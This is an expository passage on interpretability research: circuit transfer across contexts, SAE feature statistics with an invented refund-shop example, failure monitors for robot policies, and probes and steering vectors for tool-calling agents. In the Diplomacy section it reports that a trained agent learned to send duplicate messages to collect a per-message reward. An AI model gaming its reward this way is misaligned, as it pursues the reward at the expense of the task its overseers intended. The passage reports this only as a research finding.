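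A second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, gave a similar result. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as those from the same band. The own-band advantage was at most 1.9 points and was statistically significant in only one of the five models. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger here.

### How far the two results conflict

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the outcome:

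| | Rai and colleagues | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Wording, number of items, position, names or letters | How common the words are |
| Models | GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters | Five Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters |
| Circuit | Top 5% of edges by EAP-IG | About 3 to 31% of edges, by ACDC |
| Score | Logit difference | Mainly accuracy |
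| Transfer compares | Two circuits on the same prompts | One circuit on different prompts |
| Check for noise | New samples of the test prompts | New datasets and new circuits |

They agree on the most similar task, sequence completion, which is also a copying task. All nine of its pairs in the study by Rai and colleagues transferred in both directions. The study also found different-looking circuits that do the same job. The circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had an edge overlap of only 0.36, lower than most of the pairs without transfer, yet on each kind of sum the two circuits' scores matched to two decimal places.

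The scores account for part of the remaining disagreement. Logit difference registers a weaker preference for the right answer even if the answer stays the same, whereas accuracy changes only when the answer does. The choice of comparison matters too, as one of the smaller experiments by Makou and colleagues illustrates. They removed the ten unrelated words from the copying task and measured the accuracy of circuits from Pythia-160M on both versions:

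| Circuit found on | Accuracy on short prompts | Accuracy on standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Standard prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |

They report a transfer efficiency of 96.7%, the average of 80.4 / 82.7 and 88.9 / 92.4. Each ratio compares one circuit's scores on the two kinds of prompts, across a row of the table. Rai and colleagues would instead compare the two circuits on the same prompts, down each column. On standard prompts, the circuit from short prompts scores 12.0 points lower than the circuit from standard prompts. On short prompts, the circuit from standard prompts scores 6.2 points higher. With 225 test prompts, as in the main experiment, the noise floor would be about 7 points, so only the 12.0-point gap would exceed it. The same four numbers could therefore count as nearly perfect transfer in one study and as one-way transfer in the other.

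Both comparisons leave something out. Reading across a row mixes the effect of changing the prompts with how hard they are, and reading down a column mixes it with how good each circuit is in general. A calculation that uses all four numbers removes both effects if they simply add up:

home advantage = (sum of the two scores on own prompts − sum of the two scores on swapped prompts) / 2.

For the short and standard prompts, this gives (82.7 + 92.4 − 88.9 − 80.4) / 2 = 2.9 points. The table shows the same calculation for other pairs from the two studies.

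| Pair | Scores on own prompts | Scores on swapped prompts | Home advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and letters, GPT-2 small | 0.73 and 0.83 | 0.60 and 0.56 | 0.20 |
| First and eighth item, Qwen | 0.80 and 0.93 | 1.22 and 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Three and eight items, Qwen | 0.41 and 1.06 | 1.55 and 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Two known routes, small transformers | 99.9% on average | 57.7% on average | 42 points |

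Faithfulness and accuracy are different scales, so the last row isn't directly comparable with the others. But the calculation distinguishes cases that a count of one-way transfers groups together. The first- and eighth-item circuits have some advantage on their own prompts, while the circuits for three and eight items have none, because one of them is better on both sets of prompts.

The two sets of findings therefore conflict less than the headline results suggest. Makou and colleagues found little or no effect of word frequency on which mechanism the model uses, but they do not claim that all differences between circuits are meaningless. Rai and colleagues found good evidence of different mechanisms in a few pairs, especially names and letters. It is still unclear how many of the 86 one-way pairs reflect a change of mechanism.

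### The same connections in a different role

A transfer test keeps or disables connections, but doesn't show what information passes through them. A circuit could transfer perfectly even if its heads respond to different facts on the new prompts. In their experiments with arrows between A, B and C, Mohapatra and Bassett changed only the instruction and found that the same heads then influenced later parts of the model differently.

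They also asked whether this influence changed more than each part's importance for the answer. They treated the six influence values as a vector and measured how far it turned when the instruction changed, then did the same with four importance values. The influence vector turned further than the importance vector, by about 30 degrees in Gemma-2-9B, 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 12 in Qwen3-14B, and less than 1 in Falcon-H1-7B. However, a single late point in the residual stream accounted for at least 97.8% of the importance vector's squared length, so that vector could hardly turn however much the heads' importance changed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the heads stayed equally important.

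Another experiment used versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on such tasks. The right answer was "true" only if two particular arrows were both present, so if one was missing, the other could not affect the answer. Mohapatra and Bassett made the same change to an early head's output when an arrow could affect the answer and when it could not. A later head responded more strongly in the first case. This is a small conditional regularity, in which the effect of one head on another depends on a further fact in the prompt. A list of edges would not show this difference, because it could be identical in both cases.

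### When a changed circuit shows a changed mechanism

Taken together, these studies suggest a rule. A researcher can claim that a change of context changed the mechanism if three conditions hold:

1. Each circuit works well on the prompts on which it was found, with edge-level evaluation.
2. After a swap, each circuit does worse than the other context's own circuit, by more than the noise in the test prompts can explain.
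3. Circuits from repeated extractions within one context do not show the same loss when the researcher swaps them.

If the loss occurs in only one direction, the evidence supports a weaker claim: one circuit lacks something that the other context needs.

Rai and colleagues checked the second condition, but their noise floor doesn't cover the third, because they resampled the test prompts without extracting new circuits. When they extracted circuits from two halves of the same version, the edge overlap was 0.58, not far above the median of 0.45 for the seven pairs without transfer, so overlap alone would be weak evidence even for those pairs. The missing check might not change much, since circuits from repeated extractions performed almost equally well in the copying experiment. But the poor circuit for three-item lists shows that a single extraction can give a misleading result.

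To apply the rule, the refund shop could extract one circuit from refunds for its own website and another from refunds for other sellers. In this invented example, the website circuit scores 0.90 on website cases and 0.62 on other sellers' cases, while the other circuit scores 0.86 on other sellers' cases and 0.78 on website cases. The home advantage is (0.90 + 0.86 − 0.78 − 0.62) / 2 = 0.18.

The shop then draws two new batches of website refunds, extracts a circuit from each, and calculates the same figure. It does this 19 times in total. If the kind of seller made no difference, the original figure would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest of the 20. If the 19 new values all lie between −0.04 and 0.06, the shop has good evidence of a difference. If several reach 0.18, it has only measured how unstable its method is.

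These repetitions would take 38 extra circuits. With ACDC, Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits, or roughly 10 each, and their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. Gradient-based methods are much faster. The edges that recur in most of the repeated circuits also form a more reliable consensus circuit. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Combining their three extractions for each band raised accuracy by about 5 points.

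Even with a clear result, the shop wouldn't know why the mechanism changed. Refunds for other sellers may also have longer messages, different tools and less familiar product names, so the shop would have to vary each of these separately. As with reuse scores, it would also have to suspect beforehand that the seller matters.

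## Feature statistics over whole datasets

Extracting a circuit takes many runs of a model, and a researcher then has to work out what the circuit's parts do. Recording which features are active takes only one run per text, so researchers can do it for every document in a large dataset and look for patterns in the totals.

### How to summarize a feature

A feature has a separate activity on each token, so researchers first reduce these to one value per document. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, take the highest. If a feature has activities of 0, 2.1, 0 and 0.4 on the four tokens of a message, its value for that message is 2.1. From these values, researchers calculate a few simple statistics:

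- The firing rate is the share of documents in which the feature is active.
- The mean strength is its average value, either over all documents or only over those in which it is active.
- The top examples are the documents with the highest values. A person or a language model often reads them to label the feature.
- The difference in rate is the firing rate in one set of documents, such as failures, minus the rate in another, such as successes.
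- Co-occurrence measures how much more often two features are active in the same document than chance would predict.

For co-occurrence, Jiang and colleagues use normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −log p(i, j),

where p(i) and p(j) are the firing rates of the two features and p(i, j) is the share of documents in which both are active. If each feature fires in 10% of messages and both fire in 5%, they coincide five times as often as chance predicts, and the NPMI is 0.54. It is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together.

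These statistics count activity whether or not it affects the output, whereas the reuse scores for circuits count only parts that an attribution method has identified as important.

The features don't have to come from the model that wrote the text. Jiang and colleagues run all their documents through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has an SAE with 65,536 features. This lets researchers study models whose internals are secret, but the features describe the text and give no direct evidence about how the model that wrote it produced it.

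### An invented example: 65,536 features and two kinds of customer

Suppose the refund shop has records of 4,000 refunds, and its agent skipped the order lookup in 400 of them. The shop uses an SAE of the same size and compares each feature's firing rate in those 400 refunds with its rate in the other 3,600.

A feature labelled "apologetic tone" fires in 26% of the skipped lookups and 20% of the rest. To judge this gap, the shop divides it by the variation it would expect by chance:

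z = difference in rate / √[p(1 − p)(1/400 + 1/3,600)],

where p is the feature's firing rate in all 4,000 refunds, here 20.6%. The result is 2.8, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 0.5% of the time. For a single feature that would be good evidence. Among 65,536 features, however, about 320 would show such a gap even if none had anything to do with skipped lookups.

The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Here that gives about 0.0000008, which requires a z of 4.95, or a gap of about 11 percentage points at this firing rate. A threshold this strict will miss weaker real patterns. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of findings that are false, instead of trying to avoid every false finding. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends pairing SAE features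 with tests designed for large numbers of hypotheses. The shop could also pick its 20 most promising features from the refunds in March and test only those in April, at a threshold of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which would also show whether the patterns last.

A pattern that passes the correction can still be misleading. The table shows two more features, with refunds for business and private customers listed separately.

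| Feature | Customers | Active in skipped lookups | Active in refunds with a lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal greeting | Business | 150 of 250 (60%) | 450 of 750 (60%) |
| | Private | 15 of 150 (10%) | 285 of 2,850 (10%) |
| | All | 165 of 400 (41%) | 735 of 3,600 (20%) |
| Order number in message | Business | 150 of 250 (60%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
| | Private | 10 of 150 (7%) | 1,140 of 2,850 (40%) |
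| | All | 160 of 400 (40%) | 1,440 of 3,600 (40%) |

Over all customers, the greeting feature has a z of 9.5. But the agent skips the lookup for 25% of business customers and only 5% of private ones, and business customers write more formal greetings. Within each group, the greeting makes no difference to how often the agent skips the lookup.

The order-number feature has an overall difference of zero, so the shop would have discarded it. But the overall rates hide a conditional regularity, because the feature is more common in skipped lookups among business customers and less common in them among private customers. Both differences pass the correction, even though the shop now runs twice as many tests.

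Document length can mislead in a similar way. A feature that fires at random on one token in 1,000 will be active in 18% of 200-token messages and 86% of 2,000-token conversations. If the agent skips more lookups in long conversations, thousands of irrelevant features will seem to predict the error. The shop should compare conversations of similar length, or count how often a feature fires per token.

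Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, adapt two remedies from econometrics. They illustrate the problem with talk of national parks, which seems to predict a US politician's party only because public land is unevenly distributed across the states. The first remedy subtracts its group's average from each value and gives small groups more weight. For the greeting feature in the table, this would leave a difference of zero. The first remedy fails if a feature's effect reverses direction between groups, as it does for the order number. The second remedy handles that case by fitting a model in which a feature's effect can differ between groups.

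Xu and colleagues tested both remedies on summaries of bills from the US Congress, arranged so that they knew the true differences, and scored the hypotheses on held-out texts. When the groups of interest were rare, the first remedy scored 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary method. The second scored only 0.21 there, but it was the only method that worked when the direction reversed. Experts also found the hypotheses from the new methods more useful on political speeches and transcripts of mathematics lessons. People produced these texts, so the study had no model to intervene on. As with circuits, the researcher has to name the relevant groups in advance.

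### Where two language models differ

In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) used features to find which kinds of text one language model predicts better than another. They took about 80 million words from websites, books, code and articles. They used a separate model to represent each word in its context as 768 numbers, then appended the probabilities that the two compared models gave the word. They trained an SAE with 3,000 features on the resulting 770 numbers per word, with extra weight on the two probabilities. For each feature, they examined up to 50 words on which it was most active, and kept the feature only if the two models' probabilities for those words clearly differed.

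The averages did not show some of the differences. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the text much worse overall than the original version, yet it did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two. Llama and OLMo models of the same size had almost equal averages, but more features distinguished them than distinguished any other pair.

The researchers also checked whether the differences appeared when the models wrote freely. From the features that separated Llama-13B and OLMo-13B, they chose eight strings, such as tabs, commas and "https", and counted them in 500 texts from each model. For six of the eight, the expected model used the string significantly more often. Only three would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. This was a test in a new situation, since the features came from text written by others. But the researchers couldn't intervene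 on the features, because the SAE's inputs included the models' probabilities but not their internal activity.

### Hypotheses about training data and game play

Jiang and colleagues based an experiment on a pattern they found in a dataset. They looked for features in prompts that occurred together with features in responses, using 10,000 training examples for Tulu-3, an open language model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt coincided with a feature for "hope" in the response. The researchers read these examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems contained the words "I hope it is correct".

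They listed five prompt properties that might trigger the phrase and wrote new prompts that varied them. Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character. Some programming questions with these properties also triggered it, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used it. The researchers changed the prompts instead of the model's features, so the experiment shows which inputs cause the phrase but not how the model produces it internally.

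In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent's behaviour changes as it learns Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. They ran 900 records of play through an SAE with about 262,000 features, again from a different model, and looked for features whose activity rose or fell during training. A language model then grouped features with similar labels.

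To test the resulting hypotheses, they showed language models two short extracts and asked which came from later in training. Knowing the hypothesis significantly improved the models' answers for 26 of 29 hypotheses from feature groups, but for only 9 of 20 from single features and 3 of 14 from written summaries of the games. The results for 32 human participants were mixed. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28. Several of the extracts used to test the second hypothesis contained no foreign language. A pattern that holds over hundreds of games can therefore be of little use for judging a single extract.

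The statistics also showed a side effect of the training. The agent received a small reward for each message it sent, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A simple text search confirmed both behaviors.

Yan and colleagues intervened by describing ten of the behaviours in an untrained agent's instructions. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report ten games with the descriptions and ten without, and a p-value of 0.006. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, that p-value fits 20 games in each condition, and with ten the difference would fall just short of significance. The experiment also changed all ten behaviours at once, and they acknowledge that causal links remain largely untested. All the extracts came from one game environment.

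### Robots that succeed and fail

Two studies from 2026 look for features that distinguish successful from failed attempts by robots. The robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Success is easy to record in the simulated tasks.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran the model OpenVLA 500 times, from 50 starting positions in each of ten kitchen and household tasks, and it succeeded in 51.6% of the runs. They averaged its early internal activity over each camera image, trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the averages, and used the features to predict failure during a run. On 95 held-out runs, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.81, meaning that a randomly chosen failure received a higher score than a randomly chosen success 81% of the time. Predictions from the raw activity had an AUROC of 0.80.

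For each feature, the researchers then took the 30 runs with the strongest activity and counted the successes. Four features had only one success each. But for three of these, all 30 runs came from a single task, putting two moka pots on a stove. OpenVLA succeeded at this task only 12% of the time, so a feature that only detected the task would be expected to have about 26 failures in 30 runs. The researchers had also picked the most extreme of 2,048 features. The fourth, feature 480, is more convincing because its 30 runs came from four tasks.

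A vision-language model wrote descriptions of what the robot was doing when each feature became active. On held-out clips, these descriptions predicted their features' activity with an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions of other features. The descriptions varied in quality, and one did worse than chance. Rogers and colleagues did not intervene on any feature or test a new task, and they regard the features as markers of success or failure, not causes.

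Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a stricter procedure. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next", and gave a feature a name only if it passed a minimum on two measures:

precision = frames where the feature fires and the concept is true / frames where the feature fires

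recall = frames where the feature fires and the concept is true / frames where the concept is true.

If a feature fires on 200 frames and the gripper closes next on 184 of them, the feature's precision for the concept "gripper closes next" is 92%. A feature's name counted only if its precision was at least 90% both on the runs used to choose the name and on held-out runs. For OpenVLA, the held-out runs included starting positions and an entire task that had not been used to choose names. Many features had names that passed this test, but no single neurons or random directions did.

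Ahmed and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which fewer than one in 200 OpenVLA features seemed general. They attribute the difference partly to training their SAE on every token separately instead of on an average.

They also held a feature at a high value while the simulated robot moved. In OpenVLA, this made the arm move in the labeled direction for 12 of 14 concepts. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while other features had little effect. In a second model, π0.5, the arm moved along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Raising the feature for movement along +x cut the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%, even though the label correctly described when the feature was active.

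The named features detected failures about as well as the full internal activity. On π0.5 in simulation, the features had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full activity, and produced half as many false alarms. On a physical robot, neither of the two main monitors was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds. The features were less useful for explaining failures. A language model that read the record of these features named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, about as often as a simple mechanical rule.

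### Why a label may not carry over

Researchers knew about misleading labels before SAEs became common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a single neuron in the language model BERT, or a direction combining several neurons, could seem to encode one simple concept on one dataset and a different one on another. They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of the model's internal activity and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

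An SAE feature can mislead in the same way. Suppose a feature responds to any sign that a matter is already settled. In the shop's March refunds, the strongest examples might all be messages with an order number, so the shop labels it "order number". In April, the label no longer fits because the same unchanged feature also fires on tracking links and on thanks for an earlier reply.

The recent studies contain milder versions of this problem. In Rogers and colleagues' study, feature 480 marked a stalled attempt to grasp a moka pot in two tasks, but in another task it was active while the robot held a mug near an open microwave. Jiang and colleagues found that searching for documents by feature worked best when the documents resembled those used to label the features.

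In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features help a probe cope with changed inputs. For each of 113 classification datasets, they trained a probe on the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and compared it with simpler methods, including logistic regression on the model's raw activity. With plenty of ordinary data, adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered performance. They also tested the probes on altered inputs for eight of the datasets, such as text in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

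Some of these probes relied on irrelevant features. One meant to recognize the phrase "living room" included a feature for objects in scientific experiments. For this task and one other, the probe performed better on the altered inputs when the researchers kept only the feature with the most relevant label.

Both methods can also fail when familiar concepts occur in a new combination, according to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026). If a model represents more concepts than its activity has dimensions, the concepts overlap, and a simple boundary that works for the combinations seen in training may not work for others. The paper finds that an SAE's encoder also fails to recover the concepts, but solving for the few active concepts separately on each input works. New combinations are common in real work; for example, the shop may have seen many quoted order numbers and many lookup timeouts,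 but never both in one refund.

These results are consistent with those of Ahmed and colleagues, who compared features with single neurons when they tested names, whereas logistic regression can combine all of the activity. On the physical robot, a simple probe of this kind found every concept too. SAE features are therefore easier to read one at a time, but no better at detecting something the researcher already knows how to label. They may be more useful for finding patterns nobody thought to look for, which is the use *Position* (2025) argues for.

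### Joining statistics with traces

Statistics over a dataset are especially useful for rare cases. If an error occurs in one refund in 1,000, a random sample of 50 traces has only a 5% chance of including it, while a dataset of 100,000 refunds will contain about 100 examples. The dataset also shows how often the error happens and under which recorded conditions, but it doesn't show the causal path. Something else may cause both the feature's activity and the error, or the feature may have no effect on the output, like the toxicity features that Palit and colleagues disabled.

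An organization could use the statistics to choose which cases to trace. For the refund shop, this would involve four steps:

1. Find a pattern. The shop compares firing rates within each type of customer, corrects for the number of tests, and checks the surviving features on refunds from a later month. Here it finds the order-number feature among business customers.
2. Sample cases. It divides the 1,000 business refunds by whether the feature was active and whether the agent skipped the lookup, and draws cases at random from all four groups. The top examples alone wouldn't be representative.
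3. Trace them. Attribution graphs show whether the feature lies on a path to the refund, and what differs in the 300 refunds where it was active but the agent still looked up the order.
4. Intervene. The shop suppresses the feature, and for comparison suppresses random features of similar strength. It also checks that refunds which already went right still do.

Suppose the shop traces 29 of the 150 skipped lookups in which the feature was active. Suppressing the feature makes the agent look up the order in 20 of them, and suppressing random features does so in 3. Subtracting those 3 leaves 17, so the feature accounts for about 59% of the traced cases. At the same rate, it would account for roughly 88 of the 150, or 22% of all 400 skipped lookups. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 29 cases, but neither the statistics nor a single trace could have provided it.

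The shop would then repeat the last three steps for private customers, among whom the feature is associated with fewer skipped lookups. If another feature blocks the first feature's effect in these cases, the shop could replace "business customer" in its lesson with the condition that matters. It could then predict what will happen with new kinds of customers.

Two studies have carried out parts of this design. Jiang and colleagues found a pattern in a dataset and tested it with new prompts, and Ahmed and colleagues tested names on a new task and then by intervention. Neither study traced the path from the features to the output. The last two steps also require access to the agent's own activity and features trained on it. A shop that rents its model from another company may have to use a reader model for the statistics. The shop could then remove the order numbers from a random half of its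 test messages and count how often the agent looks up the order.

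## Agents using tools and long conversations

Most circuit research uses prompts of a sentence or two. An agent's prompt can run to thousands of tokens, because it contains instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The agent's own actions also change what it reads next. In 2026 several research groups tried the short-prompt methods on models that work under these conditions.

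### A direction that controls whether the model calls a tool

At each step, an agent either calls a tool or answers in text. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines this choice mainly in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. When the model calls a tool, its first token is a special marker that opens the call, so the researchers could treat the choice as the prediction of one token.

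Gong and colleagues also needed pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect, which is hard to arrange when a prompt contains several hundred tokens of instructions. In many cases, changing a single verb was enough to change whether the model used a tool. Each prompt gave the model a tool for writing files and a programming task in Python, Java or C++. One request began "Save the function body in solve.py" and its partner began "Explore the function body in solve.py". The model called the tool after action verbs such as "save", "write" and "build", and replied in text after analysis verbs such as "explore", "discuss" and "review". They kept 500 pairs in which the swap had this effect, and used 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it. Because they selected the pairs this way, the results can't show how often the verb determines whether the model calls a tool in ordinary requests.

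To locate the decision, they patched activity from the action prompt into the analysis prompt, one layer and position at a time. In later layers, the effect shifted from the verb to the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its response. At layer 24, patching that last position alone made the model call the tool on every held-out analysis prompt.

They then calculated what they call the tool-call vector:

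μ = average over the 300 pairs of (activity on the action prompt − activity on the analysis prompt),

with both activities taken at layer 24 and the last position. Adding μ on the held-out analysis prompts raised the average logit of the call marker from 25.11 to 32.50. On action prompts the logit is normally 32.28, so the vector reproduced the effect of the verb almost exactly:

(32.50 − 25.11) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 1.03.

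Subtracting μ on action prompts lowered the logit from 32.28 to 24.80, a drop of 1.04 times the gap. Both interventions switched the first token on all 200 prompts.

The vector's direction matters more than its length, but length also has some effect. In a separate test at the same layer, random vectors of equal length made the model call the tool on 18.7% of analysis prompts and stopped 2.3% of its calls on action prompts.

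### From coding tasks to customer service

Gong and colleagues next tried the vector on web searches, database queries and emails, with new tools and new verbs such as "retrieve" and "dispatch". They kept its direction but adjusted its length to match the difference between call and no-call prompts in each domain. They estimated that difference from separate pairs. The new prompts had the same general layout as the coding prompts and still differed in one verb, so the experiment tested new tools and subjects more than a new kind of situation.

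The researchers ran a harder test on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers over many turns. They applied the vector at its original strength to conversations about telecom problems, with 5,385 to 15,690 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools.

| Setting (Qwen3-8B) | Strength of the vector | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out coding prompts | Original | 100% | 100% |
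| Web, database and email prompts | Rescaled for each domain | 100% | 100% |
| Requests without an action verb | Original | 93.1% | Not tested |
| Telecom conversations | Original | 36.7% | 70.0% |

Random vectors suppressed 1.5% of the calls in the telecom conversations and induced none, so the coding prompts revealed something the model also uses there. But a company that relied on the vector to stop calls would miss almost two-thirds of them. Subtracting it lowered the logit of the call marker by 5.55 on average, compared with 7.48 on the coding prompts. Whether a reduction of that size stops a call depends on how strongly the situation favours one. Subtracting the vector at greater strength may help, but it is also less selective. On requests without an action verb, one and a half times the original strength stopped every call, but a random vector of that length also stopped 16.2%.

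The researchers repeated the work in six other models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. In customer-service conversations, suppression ranged from 36.7% in Qwen3-8B to 97.0% in Qwen3-14B, and induction from 7.5% in Qwen3.5-4B to 92.0% in Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Qwen3.5-4B had the lowest induction rate even though its vector came from telecom conversations, like those in the test, instead of coding tasks. A close match between the vector's source and the test therefore doesn't guarantee a strong effect. Control in the web, database and email prompts wasn't perfect in every model either, with an average success rate of 43.0% in Granite-3.3-8B.

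### Why control of the decision does not explain it

Activity at layer 24 results from everything the model has computed up to that point. A request to "discuss" some code, an instruction to keep replies short, or a record that an earlier call has already returned could each leave the model in a state in which it answers in text. Adding the vector might produce a call in all of these cases, so a researcher can't tell from its success which of them applied. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer results support a shared state late in the process but don't establish that explicit and implicit requests lead to it in the same way.

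The experiments also measured only whether the model opened a tool call, not whether it chose the right tool or arguments. If the refund shop added the vector to keep its agent from skipping lookups, the agent might call the tool that pays the refund instead.

To explain a decision in a given situation, researchers would have to vary the circumstances and measure how far each one moves the model along the direction. Gong and colleagues did this for the verb. The gap between action and analysis prompts was close to zero in the first fifteen layers and grew sharply in layers 20 to 23, where MLP blocks contributed 78% of it and attention heads the rest. They did not repeat this analysis on the telecom conversations.

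### What the scaffold adds

They did vary one other thing, the fixed text around the request, which they call the scaffold. It consists of role instructions, a description of the tool, and a template for tool calls. They removed parts of it and measured the average probability that the model would start a tool call. Half of the requests used an analysis verb, and half used a neutral one such as "handle" or "consider".

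| Scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85% | 0.4% |
| Without the tool description | 95% | 41% |
| Without the format template | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |

The format template creates a strong tendency to call the tool, and the tool description makes that tendency depend on the request. Part of the description's effect comes from its length, since other text of the same length had an intermediate effect. The tendency also requires a task. Empty messages and unrelated questions never led to a call.

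So the model calls the tool by default, and the analysis verb suppresses the call. The model's features fit this account. Gong and colleagues used transcoders to break the output of the MLP blocks in layers 20 to 23 into features. Those more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the gap as those more active on action prompts. When they disabled the five features (out of about 655,000) that suppressed calls most strongly, the model called the tool on 25.5% of analysis prompts. That is a large effect for five features, though something else still prevented the call on the other three-quarters of prompts.

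This part of the study comes closest to practical advice for developers, because they can change the conditions it identifies (the format template, the task and the wording of the request) without access to the model's internals. Analysis-side features also contributed more than action-side features in all seven models. But the scaffold experiment covers only one model with one tool on short coding prompts. In a long conversation, the history may matter more than the template, the task or the wording.

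### Whether the model registers that it needs a tool

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried to detect when an agent skips a necessary tool call. They labelled each step in a public dataset of multi-step agent records by whether the reference solution calls a tool there, then trained probes on SAE features from just before each step. On held-out records, the probes were right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B, where guessing would be right about half the time. Probes on the models' raw activity did better, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the features because an auditor can inspect them.

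They also had GPT-OSS choose the next step itself in 760 episodes. It failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about 75.5% of these misses. The probe was no better on missed calls than on necessary calls in general, since in the held-out test it flagged 760 of 1,027 steps that needed a tool (74%) and 23% of those that didn't. It detects that the task requires a tool, which an operator can compare with what the agent does, but it doesn't explain why the agent failed to act.

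We also learn little about the reason from the most predictive features. For GPT-OSS, they respond to numbers, measurements and formal language, which may just be common in requests that need a tool. Removing the top ten features changed the probe's prediction on four of ten steps. Tatsat and Shater point out that this tests what the probe relies on, not what the model relies on.

An agent's typical error can depend heavily on its tasks. On steps that needed no tool call, GPT-OSS made one 7.7% of the time in the first dataset and 56.3% of the time in their second, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In the second dataset, it missed only 10.8% of necessary calls. An organization that had learned from the first dataset that the agent calls too few tools would have tried to correct the wrong fault on the second.

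In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) studied how tool calls relate to each other when Qwen3-32B handles customer requests for a simulated shop. They counted two calls as linked if text from the first call's result appeared in the second call's arguments, as when one call returns a customer number and the next uses it. Of the 1,129 pairs of calls across 105 runs, 286 were linked.

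A probe on the model's activity separated linked from unlinked pairs with an AUROC of 0.869. A classifier using only the order and number of tool calls reached 0.792, and adding the tools' names raised this to 0.823. Much of the structure can therefore be predicted from the routine sequence of calls. The probe's remaining advantage also appeared on three other benchmarks where agents receive feedback and build on earlier results, but it disappeared where the model plans all its calls at once.

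The probe's output changed little when Sun and Kazakov replaced one identifier with another valid one, but changed clearly when they replaced a tool's result with an empty one, after which the agent had to change its plan. So the probe seems to track which calls depend on which, more than the values passed between them. When they patched activity from another run into the model, the probe's later readings shifted towards that run, but the agent still made the same tool call. The information is present in the model, but there is no evidence yet that it determines the next action.

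### Web agents that name elements that do not exist

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) started with errors that an agent made without wording chosen to provoke them. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on live websites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. The model had to choose from the list, and the researchers counted any action not on it as hallucinated.

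The model took 2,071 actions in 300 episodes, and 32.6% of them were hallucinated. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that was not among the available actions, instead of clicking "Shop", which was. Many of the invented elements had names like "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which are typical of websites but did not match the current page.

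The researchers trained probes at several points in the process. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.80. They then steered the model, changing its behaviour by adding to its activity the direction along which a probe separates valid from hallucinated actions. Steering worked best after the model had written a short thought and was about to specify the element. At that point, steering at layer 17 corrected 85% of hallucinated actions and turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinated ones. With the best setting at the end of the prompt, these figures were 41.5% and 10.8%. The early signal is therefore better suited to warning of hallucinations than to correcting them.

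Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the agent errs. At the observed rate, 1,000 actions include 326 errors and 674 valid actions:

errors after steering = 326 − (0.854 × 326) + (0.07 × 674) ≈ 95.

The error rate would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%. For an agent that hallucinates less often, the damage would offset more of the benefit, and below an error rate of about 7.6%, steering at these rates would create more errors than it removes. An action counts as "corrected" if it appears on the list, so it may still be the wrong choice for the task.

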